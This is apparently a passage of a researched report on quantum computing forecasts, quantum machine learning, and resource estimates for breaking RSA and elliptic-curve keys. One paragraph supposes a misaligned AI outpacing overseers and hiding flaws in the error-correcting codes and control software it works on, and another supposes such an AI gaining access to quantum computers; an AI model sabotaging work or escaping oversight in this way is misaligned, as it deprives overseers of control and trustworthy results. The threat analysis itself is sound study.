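
Here N is the number of physical qubits, p is their error rate, 0.01 is the threshold and 10⁻¹⁸ is the error rate Sevilla and Riedel required of a logical qubit. The model predicted with 90% confidence that the first such qubit would arrive between early 2026 and early 2033. It predicted that the 4,100 logical qubits needed to break a common form of encryption would arrive between 2039 and 2058, with a median of 2050. They considered their assumptions optimistic. Later estimates of the machine needed for codebreaking differ.

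Whether progress is ahead of the forecast depends on what counts as a logical qubit. Google's 2024 experiment showed a superconducting logical qubit improving as its code grew, before the model's 90% range began. But Helios, with 98 physical qubits and an error rate of about 8 in 10,000, scores only 0.03 on the index, and Willow scores lower still. The experiments met a much easier standard, since even the error rate of 5 in a million achieved on Helios is far above the index's 10⁻¹⁸. The index is probably too strict for ion traps, because it assumes a code designed for superconducting chips, and many useful calculations could tolerate far more errors. Its main warning still holds, because demonstrating one good logical qubit gives little indication of when thousands will arrive.

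Experts have generally been more optimistic than the model. In a survey that Sevilla and Riedel cite, half the respondents thought a codebreaking machine was likely by 2035. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani's 2024 survey asked 32 specialists how probable such a machine was within ten years. The average estimate was between 19% and 34%, depending on how Mosca and Piani interpreted the answers.

In the early 2020s, companies planned to reach about 1,000 logical qubits around 2030. Quantinuum now plans a machine called Sol for the second half of 2027 and a fully fault-tolerant one, Apollo, for 2029. In 2025, IBM promised 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations in 2029, and 2,000 logical qubits in 2033. These companies have machines to sell, and meeting their targets requires large advances in manufacturing. A mature machine looks unlikely before 2029 but possible in the early 2030s if most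 of the plans succeed.

### What AI has added so far

The decoder in Quantinuum's December experiment ran on AI chips but used a conventional algorithm. Lavasani and colleagues tested AI decoders by training two neural networks on simulated errors and applying them to data from Helios. The networks took between 0.2 and 0.5 milliseconds per round, fast enough to keep up. At distance 5, they failed 37 and 29 times in 21,600 runs. The best conventional decoder failed 17 times but is too slow for live use. Another conventional method kept pace and failed 18 times.

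Neural networks have done better elsewhere. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate conventional decoder, which was too slow to be practical, and 30% fewer than a faster one. *Machine-learning decoders for fusion-based quantum computing in real time* (2026), a paper involving PsiQuantum and AMD, presents decoders for machines that compute with light, designed to run while the machine is computing. The team also used language models to analyze data and explore ideas.

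Calibration means adjusting the signals that control the qubits, which drift over time. In 2025, Google researchers let a learning algorithm make these adjustments during error correction. When they introduced drift, the logical error rate was 3.5 times more stable with the algorithm than without it. The evidence that AI helps with circuit design is more modest. Perlin and colleagues prepared logical qubits with a circuit that uses the same number of two-qubit gates as circuits found by AI, so in that case AI had matched human work but not improved on it. A Harvard-led team has received $12 million to design error-correcting codes and decoders with AI, and plans to test them on quantum hardware.

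These are useful gains on particular parts of the machine, but none yet shows that AI has shortened the schedule by years. AI systems that can carry out whole research projects might shorten it that much.

### Which comes first

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that horizons on its mostly software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, horizons would double between six and seven times, a roughly hundredfold increase, in the two years or so that Quantinuum plans to take to get from Helios to Sol. If the trend continued until the end of 2029,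 when Apollo is due, ten doublings would raise the horizon to about 27,000 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

Such a long extrapolation could easily fail, and AI involves more than software tasks. But AI progress would have to slow a lot for mature quantum computers to arrive before much stronger AI. Strong AI might also build a mature quantum computer quickly, which is a more serious objection to treating the two as a race. How quickly depends on whether the field is short of ideas or of hardware.

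New methods have recently made quantum computing much more accurate. Ions sometimes slip out of the two states that represent 0 and 1, and Lavasani and colleagues found a way to return them with lasers while the machine carried out other steps. This reduced logical errors fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5, on the same computer. Perlin and colleagues used better circuits to make a logical T gate about five times as accurate as an earlier one. AI systems could probably find more improvements like these.

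Ideas can't remove hardware limits so easily. Lavasani and colleagues couldn't test gates between two logical qubits at distance 7 because Helios has too few ions. Confirming an error rate a thousand times lower than theirs by the same method would require 580 million rounds, or about nine months if each took 40 milliseconds. They expect researchers to need statistical shortcuts, which AI could help find. But someone would still have to manufacture a machine with thousands of times as many qubits. Strong AI would therefore probably shorten the wait for a mature quantum computer without eliminating it.

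If AI strong enough to threaten human control arrives before quantum computing matures, the initial contest will take place on classical computers. Overseers won't have mature quantum tools to check the AI, so safety plans that depend on them would come too late. The AI won't have quantum help either, but AI's rapid progress on classical chips suggests that it wouldn't need any. Quantum computing would matter later, and whoever controlled the strongest AI could probably build a quantum computer sooner. If that AI were misaligned, it might also be able to hide flaws in the error-correcting codes and control software it worked on.

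Large quantum computers could still arrive before advanced AI if governments restricted AI, if AI progress stalled for technical reasons, or if someone found a much easier way to build the machines. People would then have time to replace vulnerable encryption and find out whether quantum methods help with AI oversight before they faced advanced AI. But the quantum computers would still be running when that AI arrived, and it might gain access to them. The head start would help most where people had used it to make changes the AI couldn't easily undo.

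## Would quantum hardware make AI systems more capable?

A quantum computer would be more useful to an advanced AI if it made the AI itself more capable, as well as breaking codes or simulating molecules for it. The evidence so far suggests little or no gain for systems that learn from text and images, which include nearly all of today's well-known models. The prospects are better for AI that learns from quantum experiments and simulations.

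### Two arguments for quantum AI

Spiropulu and Neven begin with physics. Information has to sit in some physical thing, so the laws of physics decide which operations a computer can perform, and quantum mechanics allows more of them than classical chips use. They expect the most advanced AI to use the full set eventually, and predict that this will have happened by AI's hundredth birthday, in the 2050s. An AI with a quantum computer can do everything the same AI could do without one, so the machine would hardly make it weaker. How much stronger it would become is a separate matter, which general physics can't settle. (Neven leads Google's quantum AI lab, and Spiropulu cofounded a quantum-networking company.)

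They count at least seventy quantum algorithms that scale better than classical ones, think a quantum AI might well beat a classical one at chess or Go, and hope that quantum computers will cut the cost of training. They estimate that training a large language model takes about 10 gigawatt-hours, as much electricity as a nuclear power plant produces in ten hours. The chess claim depends on faster optimisation, but in their own table of methods they list speedups better than quadratic only for very specific optimisation problems.

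An older argument concerns computing power. In *The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues cited figures showing that the computing power used by record AI systems doubled every 3.5 months, while the power of chips doubled only every 18 months under Moore's law. Over three years, the first would grow about 1,250-fold and the second fourfold. The researchers reasoned that either progress would slow, costs would soar, algorithms would become more efficient, or someone would find a new source of computing power, for which they suggested quantum computers.

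But a quantum computer speeds up only programs with the right structure, while Moore's law made nearly every program faster. On the figures used earlier for the five-word trigger, a quantum computer would run an ordinary program about 6,000 times slower than a single classical processor. In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, the physicist Chad Orzel (2025) advises readers to stop listening to anyone who calls quantum computing the key to AI or says that extending Moore's law requires it. That advice is too sweeping for machines nobody has built, but it rightly leaves the burden of proof with the people making these claims. They have to name a quantum algorithm that does a job AI systems need done.

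### What a model does while it trains

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict the next fragment of a text. During training, a computer reads a batch of text and turns it into lists of numbers. To make a prediction, it multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer, applying a simple non-linear function between layers. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, adjusts all the weights slightly, and moves on to the next batch. A trained model repeats only the prediction step, once for every fragment it writes.

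Each of these steps is somewhat difficult for a quantum computer. The text is classical data, and all of its trillions of fragments have to be loaded into the machine. Quantum hardware is fairly well suited to multiplying by a matrix but not to the non-linear functions, because a quantum state changes only linearly between measurements and imitating anything else takes extra operations. Finding the slopes is harder. A classical computer saves intermediate results and reuses them, so it can find the slope for every weight with a few times the computation of one prediction. A quantum computer can't copy its intermediate states, and the usual method runs the circuit twice for each adjustable number, with many repetitions. For a billion weights, that means at least two billion runs per adjustment.

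Generating text with a trained model on a quantum computer would still require loading the model's weights, even though the output is a single fragment that a measurement can supply. For training, Gabor and colleagues hoped that a quantum algorithm would replace the whole loop and do all its rounds in superposition. They called this the holy grail because it might be the biggest performance gain that quantum computing could offer AI, but none of the methods they surveyed achieved it.

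### The linear-systems algorithm and its fine print

Most hopes for faster training go back to HHL, an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd devised in 2008. It solves Ax = b, where A is an n-by-n table of numbers, b is a known list of n numbers and x is the unknown list. A stretches or shrinks certain directions without turning them, by factors called eigenvalues. Solving the system means dividing the component of b along each of these directions by the matching eigenvalue. If A doubles one direction and halves another, and b has a component of 1 along each, then x has components of 1/2 and 2.

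HHL stores b in the amplitudes of log₂ n qubits, so 40 qubits are enough for about a trillion unknowns. The qubits then evolve under a process defined by A, which gives each component of b a phase that changes at a rate set by its eigenvalue. A quantum Fourier transform converts those rates into numbers held in a second group of qubits. The machine uses these numbers to rescale each component in proportion to one over its eigenvalue, then reverses the earlier steps. The rescaling sometimes fails. A measurement detects this, and the user has to start again. When it works, the amplitudes of the 40 qubits are proportional to the entries of x.

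Aaronson's *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* gives a running time that grows roughly like log(n) × κs/ε, where ε is the permitted error, s is the number of non-zero entries in each row of A, and κ is the ratio between A's largest and smallest eigenvalues. Aaronson attaches four conditions. The user must be able to load b quickly, because reading a trillion numbers one at a time takes a trillion steps, which eliminates the speedup. The machine must also be able to apply A quickly, which usually means that most of A's entries are zero. κ must stay small, since a ratio of a million makes the run about a million times as long. Finally, the user must need only a summary of x, because each run yields at most 40 bits when n is a trillion, and finding one particular entry generally takes about n runs.

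HHL still gives an exponential speedup on some linear systems. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd showed how to write any quantum calculation, including Shor's algorithm, as a linear system, but such systems are very artificial. When Aaronson wrote, only one group had worked out an application from start to finish. The application was calculating how objects scatter electromagnetic waves, and the group couldn't rule out an equally fast classical method for the same restricted problem.

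### A trillion items to load

Spiropulu and Neven describe a way to train certain wide and deep neural networks with quantum matrix methods of this kind. It applies to networks so wide that training them is close to solving a linear system, and practical language models probably don't behave like that. For n training examples, about as many weights, and t passes through the data, they estimate that training takes t × n² steps on a classical computer and n + t × log n steps on a quantum one. The first n steps load the data into a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which lets an algorithm look up many stored items in superposition.

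With a trillion examples and one pass, the classical method would take 10²⁴ steps. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in under three hours. Loading a trillion items into the QRAM at one per microsecond would take twelve days. The quantum method compares better as the dataset grows, and the two methods break even at 10¹⁴ examples, where each takes about three years. Spiropulu and Neven point out that one loaded dataset could be used to train many models. On these numbers, the quantum method would catch up after about a hundred models, each trained on a trillion examples.

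The arithmetic could therefore work if a lookup takes only about log n steps, but that is the proposal's weakest assumption. *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the best known error-corrected designs, the number of qubits multiplied by the time they are busy grows in proportion to the data. For a trillion items, each lookup would take either roughly a trillion logical qubits for a short time or a few dozen for about a trillion steps. At 264 physical qubits per logical qubit, the figure used earlier for IBM's machines, a trillion logical qubits would need about 260 trillion physical ones. With only a few dozen logical qubits, each lookup would take about twelve days at a microsecond per step.

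Aaronson adds that if every stored number needs its own active processing element, the same number of ordinary processors working in parallel could solve the linear system in about (log n)² steps without a quantum computer. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a fault-tolerant QRAM at a reasonable cost.

### How Tang removed the claimed speedups

Even QRAM with no overhead would not guarantee a quantum speedup. In 2017, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any classical method. Ewin Tang tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match it, but in 2018 she found one that came close.

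Tang's method uses the same data structure that lets a quantum computer load the data. For the list 3, 4, 0, 12, the memory stores the squares 9, 16, 0 and 144, the subtotals 25 for the first half and 144 for the second, and the total, 169. A classical computer can use these sums to draw an entry with probability proportional to its square. It picks the second half with probability 144/169, then picks an entry within the chosen half in the same way. A list of a million entries takes about 20 such choices. Measuring a quantum state that holds the list in its amplitudes would give the same probabilities.

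Such draws let a program estimate how similar two lists x and y are by their inner product, the sum of all the products xᵢyᵢ. If the squares of each list's entries add up to 1, the program draws positions i with probability xᵢ², computes yᵢ/xᵢ for each, and averages the results. About 10,000 draws give the answer to within 0.01, however long the lists are. A quantum computer needs roughly 100 steps, which is only a quadratic gain. Aaronson had earlier made the same observation about a quantum method for sorting data into clusters.

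Researchers have extended Tang's approach, called dequantization, to several other quantum machine-learning algorithms. It works best on data in which a few patterns explain most of the variation. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* with a number ρ, the overall size of a table's entries divided by the most the table, used as a matrix, can stretch any vector. When κ and the accuracy are fixed, quantum algorithms need about ρ lookups and the best classical ones need about ρ⁴. Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that in the worst case no classical algorithm of this kind can do substantially better.

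That leaves a fourth-power advantage, which is much more useful than a quadratic one. At ρ = 100, the paper's hardest tables have roughly 10,000 rows and columns, and the quantum algorithm needs on the order of 100 lookups, compared with 100 million for the classical one. Those 100 million lookups amount to reading the entire table, but an ordinary chip does that in well under a second. The comparison also leaves out the work of preparing the data for either machine. Someone with a new table and one question about it has to handle every entry anyway.

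### Flat landscapes

Another approach avoids HHL and copies the way neural networks learn. The user builds a quantum circuit whose gates have adjustable angles, runs it, measures the error in the output, and changes the angles to reduce it. These circuits can run on small, noisy machines, which made them popular.

Jarrod McClean and colleagues found a serious difficulty with them in 2018, called the barren plateau. A deep circuit with random angles spreads its state across nearly all of the 2ⁿ amplitudes, and the measured error then stays close to an average value whatever the angles are. The slope, or how much the error changes as one angle changes, typically shrinks like 2^(−n/2), so with 50 qubits it is about 3 in 100 million. Detecting a slope that small above the randomness of measurement takes around 10¹⁵ runs for one angle, or 36 years at a microsecond per run. In *Quantum machine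 learning*, Grigoryan (2026) teaches students to recognise when barren plateaus make gradient descent, the standard training method, useless.

Some circuits avoid the plateau because they are shallow or have a special structure, but the same structure may let a classical computer simulate them. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) treats this as a possible trade-off rather than a law, since researchers can now train some circuits that nobody knows how to simulate on a classical computer.

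Tests on ordinary data have been disappointing. Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld compared 12 quantum models with classical ones on 160 datasets. According to *Quantum Encoding Agents* (2026), the classical models frequently did as well or better. The quantum models were small, so this doesn't rule out an advantage at larger sizes. Spiropulu and Neven also leave the question open. They note that classical neural networks succeeded by trial and error before anyone could explain why, and they write "We don't know yet" about whether the theoretical advantages will matter in practice.

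### What a proven advantage looks like

Quantum computers have an exponential advantage on at least one learning problem with classical data, assuming that discrete logarithms are hard for classical computers. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes the construction, which Yunchao Liu and colleagues published in 2021. A small version takes the remainders when successive powers of 2 are divided by 11, which are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1, and labels the first five "plus" and the last five "minus". When the numbers are sorted from 1 to 10, the labels are minus, plus, minus, plus, plus, minus, minus, plus, minus, plus, which looks random. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no known classical learner could do much better than guessing, however many examples it was given. A quantum computer can use Shor's algorithm to recover the original order, which makes the labels easy to predict.

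The example shows that quantum learning can be far more powerful in principle. That power may not help with photographs or prose, because Liu and colleagues built their dataset around a pattern that Shor's algorithm can find, and nobody has shown that natural datasets contain patterns of this kind.

The strongest recent results get closer to realistic problems. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) used real film reviews and genetic measurements. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied learning from quantum states. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues trained a quantum model to generate strings of bits.

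| Result | Task and data | Quantum machine | Classical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Classify film reviews and summarise RNA profiles of cells | Under 60 logical qubits, performance predicted on a classical computer | 10,000 to a million times more memory |
| Chakrabarti and colleagues | Sample from the solution of specially constructed linear systems | None, a mathematical proof | About the fourth power of the number of lookups |
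| Danaci and colleagues | Predict a measurement on artificial quantum states | 30 to 40 noisy qubits, simulated and extrapolated | Months or years of extra measurements |
| 2025 generative experiment | Produce bit strings like those from certain quantum circuits | 68 physical qubits, actually run | No known efficient classical method |

### Sixty qubits and a few hundred megabytes

Zhao and colleagues make the most important claim for AI, because their data are classical and their method doesn't need QRAM. The method, called quantum oracle sketching, reads one random item at a time, uses it to rotate part of a quantum state slightly, and discards it. Suppose a table has 1,000 entries, each 0 or 1, and the machine reads 100,000 random samples, so each entry turns up about 100 times. If the machine rotates the phase of an entry's amplitude by 1.8 degrees whenever it reads a 1 there, the entries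 that contain a 1 end up rotated by about 180 degrees, which flips their sign, while the others don't change. The result is close to what a QRAM lookup would have produced, and holding the addresses takes only about ten qubits.

They proved that a small quantum computer can classify data this way, while any classical machine that can do the same in general needs exponentially more memory. The proof doesn't assume that any problem, such as factoring, is hard. The result is consistent with Holevo's limit on reading out qubits because the user wants one prediction, not the whole dataset. Huang, Choi and colleagues describe a related case in which a quantum message of about n qubits can replace a classical one of about 2^(n/2) bits. For n = 40, a few dozen qubits can replace about a million bits.

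However, the saving is in memory. The philosopher of physics Amit Hagar describes it as "a memory compression, not a speedup", and Zhao and colleagues say that a classical computer with enough memory may be faster in practice. In their tests, enough memory means room for 60 million numbers (a million times 60), or 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which is less than a cheap phone has.

The larger claim is about scale, since the classical memory required grows exponentially while the quantum memory barely grows, but the time required grows too. The number of samples is proportional to NQ²/ε, for a table of N entries, Q lookups and a total error of ε. A billion entries, 100 lookups and an error of 0.1 would require about 10¹⁴ samples, leaving out constant factors. At one per microsecond, that takes about three years, and the machine sees each entry about 100,000 times. Unless fresh samples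 keep arriving, someone has to store the data and replay them, which takes the classical memory that the method was meant to save. The method therefore suits a particle collider or a telescope that produces more data than anyone can keep, and is a poor fit for training language models, because developers already store their text. The tasks are also much simpler than modelling language. One is to draw a straight boundary between two categories, and another is to find the main direction in which data vary.

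Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, tested the method on matching DNA sequences. It needed relatively few samples, but the circuits were still too deep for current machines. Markidis had to prepare them in advance on a classical computer, which loses the guaranteed memory saving. The full version requires a quantum state that lasts through the entire stream of data and a controller that feeds in new samples during the calculation. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026) extends the theory to networks of connected points.

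### Data that are quantum to begin with

The advantage of quantum hardware is easiest to defend when the data comes from a quantum sensor or another quantum computer. Text and images reach a computer as ordinary bits, but these sources can pass on an unmeasured quantum state. Measuring that state too early destroys information that no amount of classical computing can restore.

Danaci and colleagues tested this on a task they call contrived. Each state of n qubits hides a pattern of plus and minus signs in its 2ⁿ amplitudes. A secret rule pairs the amplitudes, and for each new state the learner has to name one pair and say whether its two signs agree. A quantum learner works out the rule from examples, then runs a short circuit that makes the members of each pair interfere. Without noise, it needs only one copy of the state. A learner that measures first must do so before it knows the rule,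 so its records contain very little about the pairs that matter. With noise included, the measure-first learner would need months or years to match the quantum learner at 30 to 40 qubits, even at one copy per microsecond, or about 30 trillion copies a year. These estimates use a formula to extend simulations of measurement circuits of up to 22 qubits, though a 2022 experiment on 40 superconducting qubits had already shown a related advantage.

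Whether this makes AI more capable depends on how much useful quantum data there is. Today's quantum sensors mostly use single particles, but the largest advantages need states of many particles. Engineers would also have to move those states into a quantum computer without spoiling them. An AI scientist with such equipment might discover things about materials or fundamental physics that its rivals couldn't, but it wouldn't become better at writing software or persuading people.

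Tomašev and colleagues expect the earliest practical benefit to come indirectly, with a quantum computer calculating how some molecules or materials behave and a classical AI model training on the results. This has theoretical support, since a modest classical model trained on the right examples can sometimes solve problems that are too hard to compute from scratch. Tomašev and colleagues also think such data could become "a compounding strategic advantage". But anyone who obtains a copy can train on it without owning a quantum computer, so the advantage lasts only as long as the owner keeps the data secret.

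### Three routes to superintelligence

Grabowska and Gunia considered three ways quantum computers might lead to superintelligence: hypercomputation, faster versions of existing AI methods, and minds that arise from quantum effects. They concluded that none of these provides a route.

On hypercomputation, Grabowska and Gunia argue that people have long tied superintelligence to growing computing power, that mathematics and physics limit what any machine can compute, and that quantum computers can't get past those limits. These claims are right, but they don't rule out a contribution from quantum computers, because nobody has shown that superintelligence would have to compute the uncomputable. The graphics processors behind today's AI can't solve the halting problem either, and a 1950s computer could run the same programs given enough memory and time. By Grabowska and Gunia's reasoning, graphics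 processors contributed nothing to AI. A quantum computer's contribution would depend on how much faster it did the work that intelligence requires.

They argue similarly about problems that probably have no efficient solution on any computer, such as exact inference in large probabilistic networks. Yet they also cite research suggesting that people look for satisfactory answers instead of optimal ones. If people can get by with approximations, so can an AI, and a quantum computer that improved those approximations would be useful.

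Their discussion of AI methods is better supported. They look mainly at reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. Studies have found quadratic speedups in how the agent reaches decisions, but the agent still has to try actions and observe the results. A robot learning to walk has to take physical steps, which a faster processor doesn't speed up. Quantum methods could help more where the whole environment is a simulation that can run in superposition. Grabowska and Gunia also doubted that existing AI methods were close to general reasoning. Two years later, GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the main proof in the paper by Chakrabarti and colleagues, which weakens that premise. But the model did so on classical chips, which supports Grabowska and Gunia's practical conclusion.

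The last route depends on how human minds work. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that consciousness comes from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons, and that these processes do something no algorithm can. The usual objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for quantum superpositions to last. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that they would survive there for less than a trillionth of a second, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Defenders of the theory dispute the assumptions behind that estimate. But even if Penrose and Hameroff are right, a quantum computer wouldn't be enough to build such a mind, because it can only compute what a classical computer could eventually compute too.

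Neven has a different theory, in which a moment of consciousness occurs whenever a superposition forms. Spiropulu and Neven report early, unpublished data in which isotopes of xenon, an anaesthetic gas, differ in how strongly they anaesthetise. Isotopes of an element are chemically almost identical but can differ in a quantum property called nuclear spin, so a confirmed difference would suggest that quantum effects matter in anaesthesia. It would fall far short of showing that the brain uses quantum effects to think faster. Grabowska and Gunia point out that people are bad at factoring large numbers, which would be strange if the brain were a quantum computer.

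## What codebreaking with a quantum computer would give each side

Codebreaking is the clearest case of a large quantum speedup on an important task, because much of the internet's security depends on the difficulty of factoring and similar problems.

### Public keys and signatures

A symmetric cipher uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so two people have to share the key before they can exchange encrypted messages. Public-key cryptography avoids this by giving each person a public key and a linked private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. A web browser and a server typically use a public-key method to agree on a new symmetric key, then use that key to encrypt the rest of their conversation.

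A private key can also sign files. The signature is a number calculated from the file and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that it matches the file. If someone alters the file, the check fails. Phones and computers run this check before installing a software update.

Both uses need a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two most common systems, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In RSA-2048, that product is 2,048 bits (617 digits) long. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number d, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point on a curve to itself d times. Recovering d from the two points is the discrete logarithm problem. According to *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms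 with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026), a 256-bit curve is about as secure against classical attack as RSA with 3,072 bits.

### Factoring 21 by finding a period

To factor 21 with Shor's algorithm, for example, the user picks a number that shares no factor with it, such as 2. The powers of 2 leave the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1 when divided by 21, and then the remainders repeat, so the period is 6. Since 2⁶ leaves a remainder of 1, 2⁶ − 1, or 63, is a multiple of 21. It also equals (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1), or 7 × 9. Neither 7 nor 9 is a multiple of 21, so each must share a factor with it. A quick classical method finds those factors, 7 and 3.

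The hard part is finding the period, which can have hundreds of digits for a 617-digit number. For 21, the quantum computer puts nine qubits into an equal superposition of the exponents from 0 to 511. It then calculates the remainder for each exponent and stores the results in a second group of qubits. Suppose a measurement of the second group gives 8. The first group now holds a superposition of the exponents that give a remainder of 8, which are 3, 9, 15 and so on up to 507. Measuring the first group straight away would give one of these exponents at random and would not show the spacing between them.

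Instead, the machine applies the quantum Fourier transform. The amplitudes reinforce each other near multiples of 512/6, or about 85.3, and mostly cancel everywhere else, so the most likely results are 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 and 427. If the result is 427, the user divides it by 512 to get 0.834. The closest fraction with a denominator below 21 is 5/6, which gives the period 6. A result of 256 would suggest a period of 2, but 2² is 4, not 1, so the user would run the machine again. About a third of runs give the right period directly.

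Some starting numbers don't work either. When the powers of 4 are divided by 21, the remainders repeat with a period of 3, which is odd and so can't be halved. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, explain why at least half of all starting numbers work when the number to factor is a product of two odd primes. For elliptic curves, the machine adds *a* copies of the starting point and subtracts *b* copies of the public key. The result stays the same when *b* rises by 1 and *a* rises by the private key, *d*, so the repeating pattern reveals *d*.

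### Why symmetric ciphers lose much less

Researchers know of no pattern like this in a good symmetric cipher such as AES, so a quantum attacker would have to use Grover's algorithm. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and Grover's algorithm would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps to find the right one. At a millisecond per step, the speed assumed earlier, the search would take 460 million years. Finishing within a year would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ machines working together. A 256-bit key would require about 3 × 10³⁸ steps.

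An attacker with a quantum computer would break the public-key exchange at the start of a conversation to get the symmetric key, rather than attack AES directly.

### From a billion qubits to 23,000

In 2012, researchers thought that breaking RSA-2048 would take a billion physical qubits, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits connected only to their neighbours, one error per 1,000 gates, and a microsecond for each round of error checks. They described their figures as ballpark estimates.

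Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, kept those assumptions and reduced the total to under a million qubits. Much of the saving came from storing a long number as its remainders after division by many small primes. For example, 99 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13 and 14 when divided by 17, and no other positive number below 221 leaves both remainders. The circuit works on one short remainder at a time and reuses the same qubits for the next. This takes more steps, so the running time rose from eight hours to about five days. The number of qubits multiplied by the running time in days therefore fell much less, from 5.9 million to about 4.5 million. Gidney's design needs about 1,400 logical qubits, roughly a third of the 4,100 in Sevilla and Riedel's forecast.

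Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without assuming better hardware. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, kept Gidney's hardware model and used one table lookup for several primes, which mainly saved time. They partly extrapolated their figures from samples of the full calculation.

The much lower estimates all depend on different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses more compact error-correcting codes, but these need each qubit to connect to ten others. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses neutral atoms, which make compact codes easier but each step slower. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Alice & Bob, use "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that rarely flip between 0 and 1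 by accident. Their main estimate assumes that a qubit lasts about 100 years between such flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If it lasted only an hour, the estimate would rise from 23,000 qubits to about 45,000.

Elliptic-curve keys are easier targets for a quantum computer than RSA keys because they are shorter. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking a 256-bit key takes 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations in these circuits. Gidney's method for RSA-2048 takes 6.5 billion.

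| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time per key | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting grid |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting, ten links per qubit |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
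| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | Cat qubits |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | Superconducting grid |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Superconducting grid |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 1 hour | Cat qubits |

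The algorithm is known to work. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents formalised the attacks on RSA-2048 and a common elliptic curve so that Lean could check them. It is less certain that anyone can build the hardware. Even the cat-qubit design needs more than 200 times as many qubits as Google's Willow chip has, and nobody has yet made cat qubits of the quality it requires.

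AI is already reducing the quantum computing resources needed for the attack. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, withheld their circuits so that attackers couldn't use them, and published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. By June, André Schrottenloher had openly published circuits of about the same size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, improved the main step of the elliptic-curve attack. Circuits were scored by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of Toffoli gates, and by late July the contestants had cut the starting circuit's score by 86%. Their best score was less than half of Google's, although the two circuits don't do exactly the same job.

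*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to replace one long computation with 102 shorter ones. The largest is just over a quarter the size of a leading single-run design, so a less reliable machine could run it, but the total work is almost nine times as great. Keeping circuit designs secret will probably not delay codebreaking much when AI can help people rediscover them.

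### Reading stored traffic

Such a machine could break only one key at a time. In a year, it could break about 26,000 elliptic-curve keys at 20 minutes each, or about 120 RSA keys at three days each. Modern web connections use a new key for every session, so each recorded session would need its own run. The machine's owner would therefore have to choose targets carefully.

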